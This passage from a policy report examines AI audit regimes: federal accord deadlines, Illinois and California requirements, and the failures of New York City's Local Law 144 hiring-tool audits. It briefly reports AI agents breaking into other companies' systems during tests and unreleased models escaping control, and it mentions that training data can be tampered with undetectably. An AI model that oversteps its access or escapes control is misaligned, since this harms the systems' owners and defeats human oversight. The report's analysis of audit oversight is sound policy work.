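| 31 December 2026 | The six companies have an internal safety team and an external auditor | The companies announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | The companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | The companies have minimum internal standards for those controls |
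| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's annual audits begin | California's criteria for verification organisations are due |
| 1 January 2029 | California bars unregistered auditors from covered audits | No new standard is due |

The companies are thus supposed to hire auditors a month before they have the standards that those auditors might check. Hiring early can be reasonable, because contracts and security arrangements take time, and a company preparing for its first financial audit also hires the auditor before the accounts are ready. But a company that has already hired an auditor and has four weeks to produce minimum standards may ask the auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work, which is why ISO's rules forbid certifiers to advise their clients.

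The bigger weakness is that these will be "internal standards". The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. But each of the six companies could set a different minimum. If one required a person to approve every connection to the internet and another required only a log that someone reviews weekly, an auditor could truthfully report that both met their standards.

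The announced dates include no deadline for finishing an audit, and they leave open how much access the auditor will have and whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The board reviews probably can't depend on the audits, so in January the directors will mostly be reviewing what the company's own staff tell them. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and its board committee meets on 31 January, the auditor will have had one month, including the holidays. Brundage and colleagues allow a few weeks to a few months for even their most limited kind of audit.

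The task force has no obvious way to punish a company that misses a deadline. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration has some informal power over companies that want federal contracts, but a buyer reading an audit report can't tell whether the administration has used that power.

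State law may make voluntary promises a little easier to enforce. Illinois forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a company announces in 2027 that an independent auditor monitors the safety of its models, when the auditor has only spent two days reading policy documents. The company could face a penalty in Illinois, even if its promise to the federal government was voluntary.

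The accord could also be useful practice. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before Illinois requires one, and the auditors hired this winter will have a year to learn what access they need and which claims they can support. If the companies published even a summary of those trials, which they haven't promised to do, the phrase "generally accepted" would have something to refer to by 2028.

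### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

Congress could replace much of this with a single national rule, but the proposals in circulation differ on who should be allowed to evaluate AI. The House discussion draft of June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require evaluators to have a licence, while a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress would not. Politico published the text of Anthropic's bill on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

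Anthropic's text would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the text weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Licensing evaluators could shut out small specialist laboratories, but without a licence or some other form of approval, the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal. The developers under evaluation, including Anthropic, would have an obvious interest in being free to choose their evaluators.

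A Senate draft would instead impose a duty of care on developers. Unless Congress also named a standard or an approved evaluator, courts would have to decide what a careful developer does, and lawyers on both sides would cite whatever NIST, ISO and the evaluators had published by then. Another bill would have created a federal AI Safety Board, but opponents blocked it. A permanent board with its own staff might have been well suited to write the auditing standard that Illinois needs, if Congress had given it that task.

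Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws. Anthropic's proposal would have overridden some of them, and after the leak the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If Congress passed a version that overrode state audit requirements, the Illinois requirement could be overridden before any auditor started work.

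## Should voluntary guidelines come before binding rules?

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, although nobody has yet written a standard for those audits. Critics of the requirement think the state should have waited. They want NIST and the standards bodies to publish voluntary guidelines first and companies and evaluators to try them out, with binding rules coming later, if at all.

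Supporters of this order seldom spell out the whole argument, but it seems to need four premises:

- Methods for evaluating AI are too immature to fix in law.
- Voluntary use will improve them.
- Buyers, insurers and courts give companies enough reason to adopt them in the meantime.
- Legislators can later make binding whatever has worked.

Technology trade groups come closest to arguing that voluntary guidelines should come first. The law firm Akerman collected their objections while the Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) complained that Illinois lacked "the necessary infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators". It wanted the state to copy Virginia and Connecticut, which told state agencies to study independent verification before requiring it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private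 auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

In Congress, the VET AI Act would supply the voluntary texts, but nothing in it commits anyone to the later, binding step.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that methods are immature is true of measurement. Tests go out of date quickly, so writing a list of test questions into a statute would be foolish. But an audit law also needs rules on who may be an auditor, which records auditors may see and who may read their reports. Financial auditors settled most of these issues decades ago, so immature benchmarks are no reason to delay such rules. Standards tend to trail the technology, so legislators who wait for mature ways of testing the newest models may never get them.

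Voluntary use improves a method only if users report what went wrong. Some do, like the Princeton researchers who told NIST that its draft neglected reliability. But a developer has little reason to announce that its evaluator missed a dangerous ability, and most of the government's voluntary testing is confidential. Evaluators would also learn most from difficult clients, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

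Whether buyers, insurers and courts provide enough pressure depends on who would be hurt. A hospital has good reason to demand tests of the medical model, because a bad draft would hurt its own patients and its insurer would pay. But people killed by a pathogen that a chatbot helped someone make would have had no contract with the developer. Their families could sue, but the damages might far exceed everything the developer owned. The case for voluntary guidelines is therefore stronger for the medical model than for the most capable general-purpose models, which is roughly where Illinois has drawn the line.

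Legislators sometimes make an established voluntary standard binding. Congress did this with the standard for dressers, but only after children had died. Legislators need to know which standards have worked. If nobody has measured that, they may adopt the most popular standard, which could be popular because its requirements are weak.

### The case for binding rules now

Twenty organisations and five individuals made the opposing case in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They want Congress to give the government, instead of AI companies, the power to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal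 law that lets states go further.

Their argument is mainly about trust. They write that after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, companies have still not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped control. Voluntary disclosures "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping their own safety commitments.

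The immaturity of evaluation methods is a weak answer to that last complaint, because an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise by reading its records. The demand for government standards is less developed, because the signatories don't name an agency to write them or describe what they would contain. NIST's small AI centre, the obvious candidate, would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies and their evaluators.

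The trade groups reply that a mandate without a usable standard produces empty audits. According to Akerman, CCIA predicted "process for process's sake" in Illinois, and the head of Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, called the planned regime "all liability and no standards". These groups represent companies that would rather not be audited, but they may still be right. There is some evidence on this from New York City, which has required audits of some AI tools since July 2023.

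### What New York City required

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

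Those rules include a formula for the *impact ratio*. The auditor divides the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule".

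The city did not adopt 0.8 or any other number as a passing score. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the result, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

New York is therefore an imperfect test of the trade groups' warning, because its auditors had a more exact standard than auditors in Illinois will have. If many of the New York audits were still empty, supplying a formula is not enough to prevent empty audits.

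### Why so few audits appeared

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for evidence that employers were obeying the law (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). They checked 391 employers, spending at most half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

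This doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others could have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

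Some employers probably had audits and hid them. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Withholding it may have been cheaper than publishing it. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing a low impact ratio gives plaintiffs evidence. This counts against the idea that courts will push companies towards voluntary standards. Fear of a lawsuit may lead a company to test its product carefully, but it may also lead the company to skip testing or keep the results to itself.

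### Faults in the audit standard

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by early November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. They concluded that violations of the city's rules accounted for only a small part of the audits' problems. Many audits followed the rules and still revealed little about bias.

The rules let an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. About one in six reports used test data, and in some of these the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores come out about the same for every group, even if the software scores real applicants unequally. The rules also let an employer rely on figures pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if few or none come from its own hiring.

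Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose 100 men apply and 50 advance, while 100 women apply and 45 advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.9, which looks fine. But another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and their ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 advanced instead, the ratio would be about 1.08.

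Gerchick and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for the audits that gave enough detail. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every missing applicant belonged to a single group. The share fell to 28% assuming the missing applicants resembled the others, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an employer not to disclose on its website.

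Auditors even disagreed about which groups to count when finding the highest group's rate, which is the denominator of the impact ratio. As a result, 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible when every rate is divided by the highest one.

The law still had some value. More than half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish results that could embarrass them. Publication also allowed researchers to discover the random scores and the missing applicants. Voluntary use is supposed to improve methods through this kind of criticism, but in New York the critics had results to examine only because the city required employers to publish them.

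### Faults in enforcement

A better formula would not have helped much if nobody checked the results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 that called the city department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

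The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations. A bigger weakness is that the review covered only companies that had published something, so it could not detect employers that had published nothing.

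According to Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a firm that sells these audits, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test complaints were misdirected. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a way to find violations without waiting for complaints.

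It is unclear whether the law let the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues thought it did not, whereas the comptroller's staff concluded that it did and that the department rarely used this power.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. However, even under a tougher commissioner, the department can't punish auditors for practices the rules permit.

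The table separates the two kinds of fault. Several of the remedies follow recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues or by Wright and colleagues.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers could decide that the law didn't cover their tool | Scope of the law | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Auditors could use random scores | Audit standard | Require test data that resemble real applicants |
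| Missing applicants could hide a low ratio | Audit standard | Require the possible range as well as the ratio |
| Employers overwrote or removed old audits | Publication rules | Keep every audit in a public register |
| Complaints went astray | Enforcement | Train hotline staff and track complaints |
| Reviewers missed problems in published audits | Enforcement | Use the city's own technical experts |

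The trade groups were right that a law can produce many uninformative audits. But none of these remedies requires a better science of AI evaluation. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, so New York was working with one of the more mature measures available. Its problems came from ordinary flaws in drafting and administration.

Frontier audits will be harder, because there is no agreed formula for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon. But Illinois has avoided two of New York's mistakes. It defines the companies it covers by revenue and computing power, which are much harder to redescribe than a hiring decision, and it requires developers to send the state a redacted copy of each report.

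### Whether voluntary standards change what companies do

Voluntary guidelines also need evidence that they work, since companies can adopt them without changing anything that matters. Most of the useful research is on older ISO standards for managing quality or pollution.

In 2010 the economists David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard. The adopters were more likely to survive than similar companies without the standard, and the survivors grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The study offers more support for the standard's business benefits than for its effect on safety.

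A more relevant 2005 study by the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash covered more than 3,000 American industrial plants. It found that plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than the others did, even after accounting for each plant's past emissions and record of obeying the law. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, ISO 14001 sets no limit on harm and only requires a system for managing it. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that a management standard can do good without setting a required level of performance.

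But all of those plants were major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act, with legal limits to meet and inspectors who could fine them. Potoski and Prakash showed that a voluntary standard can add to binding law, but they did not test whether one works without it. Most American AI developers face no comparable limits or inspectors.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when a voluntary code has no penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Some members may have joined mainly for the reputation.

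There is almost no evidence either way for AI standards. Lane's report for NIST finds that very little research examines whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and that most of it is descriptive. Research on standards for emerging technologies is even scarcer and may not exist. One reason is that people often treat finishing a standard as the goal. An earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies "do not track the impact of their standards once completed".

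The effect of a voluntary standard is also hard to measure because companies choose whether to adopt it. Lane gives the example of LEED, a standard for environmentally friendly buildings. The companies that helped write it and adopted it early were probably unusual already, so a simple comparison with other companies would make LEED look more effective than it was.

Suppose the same happened with a standard for medical models. Before it came out, models from developers that would later adopt it made dangerous errors in 3% of drafts, and other developers' models made them in 5%. A year after publication, the rates were 1.5% and 4%. Someone promoting the standard could credit it with the gap of 2.5 percentage points, or with the adopters' improvement of 1.5 points. But the other developers improved by 1 point without it, so a fairer estimate of its effect is 0.5 points. Even that assumes the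 two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

Lane recommends deciding in advance what a standard is supposed to change and what would have happened without it. NIST could start now, before it finishes its standard on testing. For example, it could offer free help with the new methods to a randomly chosen half of the small evaluators that wanted it, then give every evaluator the same model with known faults and count how many faults each one found. This trial would need no new technology, though randomised trials can be expensive. Without a test like this, legislators in 2030 won't know which of the standards companies adopted worked.

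### A standing board for audit standards

One compromise is the permanent AI Audit Standards Board that Manheim and colleagues propose. Besides testing finished models, auditors would look at how a company collects its data and trains its models, partly because someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the finished model. They would also examine whether employees take safety seriously, as aviation regulators do with airlines. People harmed by AI would have a say in what auditors check.

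A board like this would make a binding law work better, but it is not much of a substitute for one. It could have fixed much of New York's audit standard. Within months, it might have ruled that random scores are not acceptable test data and settled which groups to compare. But it could not have made the hotline pass on complaints, or made employers follow its rulings unless the city had required them to. Manheim and colleagues accept that audit standards don't necessarily imply regulation.

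The board would also need money that didn't depend on pleasing developers. American accounting offers a model. Since 2002, public companies have had to pay a fee to support the board that writes accounting rules. A compulsory levy on large AI developers would be safer than donations from them, but it would require an act of Congress, so the board could hardly start much sooner than a binding law.

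### A fixed duty with a method that can change

The other compromise is to require audits by law now and leave the methods to revisable standards. The statute would specify which companies need an audit, how independent the auditor must be, what the auditor may see, who gets the report and what the penalties are. A public agency would keep a list of acceptable methods and replace them as better ones appeared.

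Illinois has enacted the duty but has not assigned anyone to keep the list. New York City had both parts. The city council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the department, which needed two rounds of rule-making and postponed the start twice before issuing final rules in April 2023, according to Wright and colleagues. In the meantime, employers, auditors and civil society groups argued over the scope of the law. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool, and that definition let many employers decide that the law did not apply to them. A legislature that uses this approach should therefore define the scope itself and delegate only the measurement.

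The statute might require a frontier developer to have an independent auditor test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, "using a method on the agency's current list". The list would be short at first. Until it covered a given risk, the agency could accept any published method that the auditor documented well enough for someone else to repeat. NIST's guidelines and the evaluators' own specifications would be natural candidates, so people would keep writing and testing these voluntary documents after the law took effect. Developers would know what they had to do, and a public agency, rather than a private committee, would decide when the requirement changed.

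Lawsuits would still give companies a reason to hide bad results. Legislators could offer some protection to a company that publishes a poor result and promptly fixes the fault. That would probably produce more honest reports, but it would leave people the fault had already harmed somewhat worse off, so the protection should be narrow.

A mediocre method might also stay on the list because auditors have built their businesses around it. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues could compare thirteen reports from 2024 with the previous year's, and almost all used the same auditor and type of data as before. If each method expired after two years, the agency would have to review it again, although an agency as short-staffed as New York's might just renew everything.
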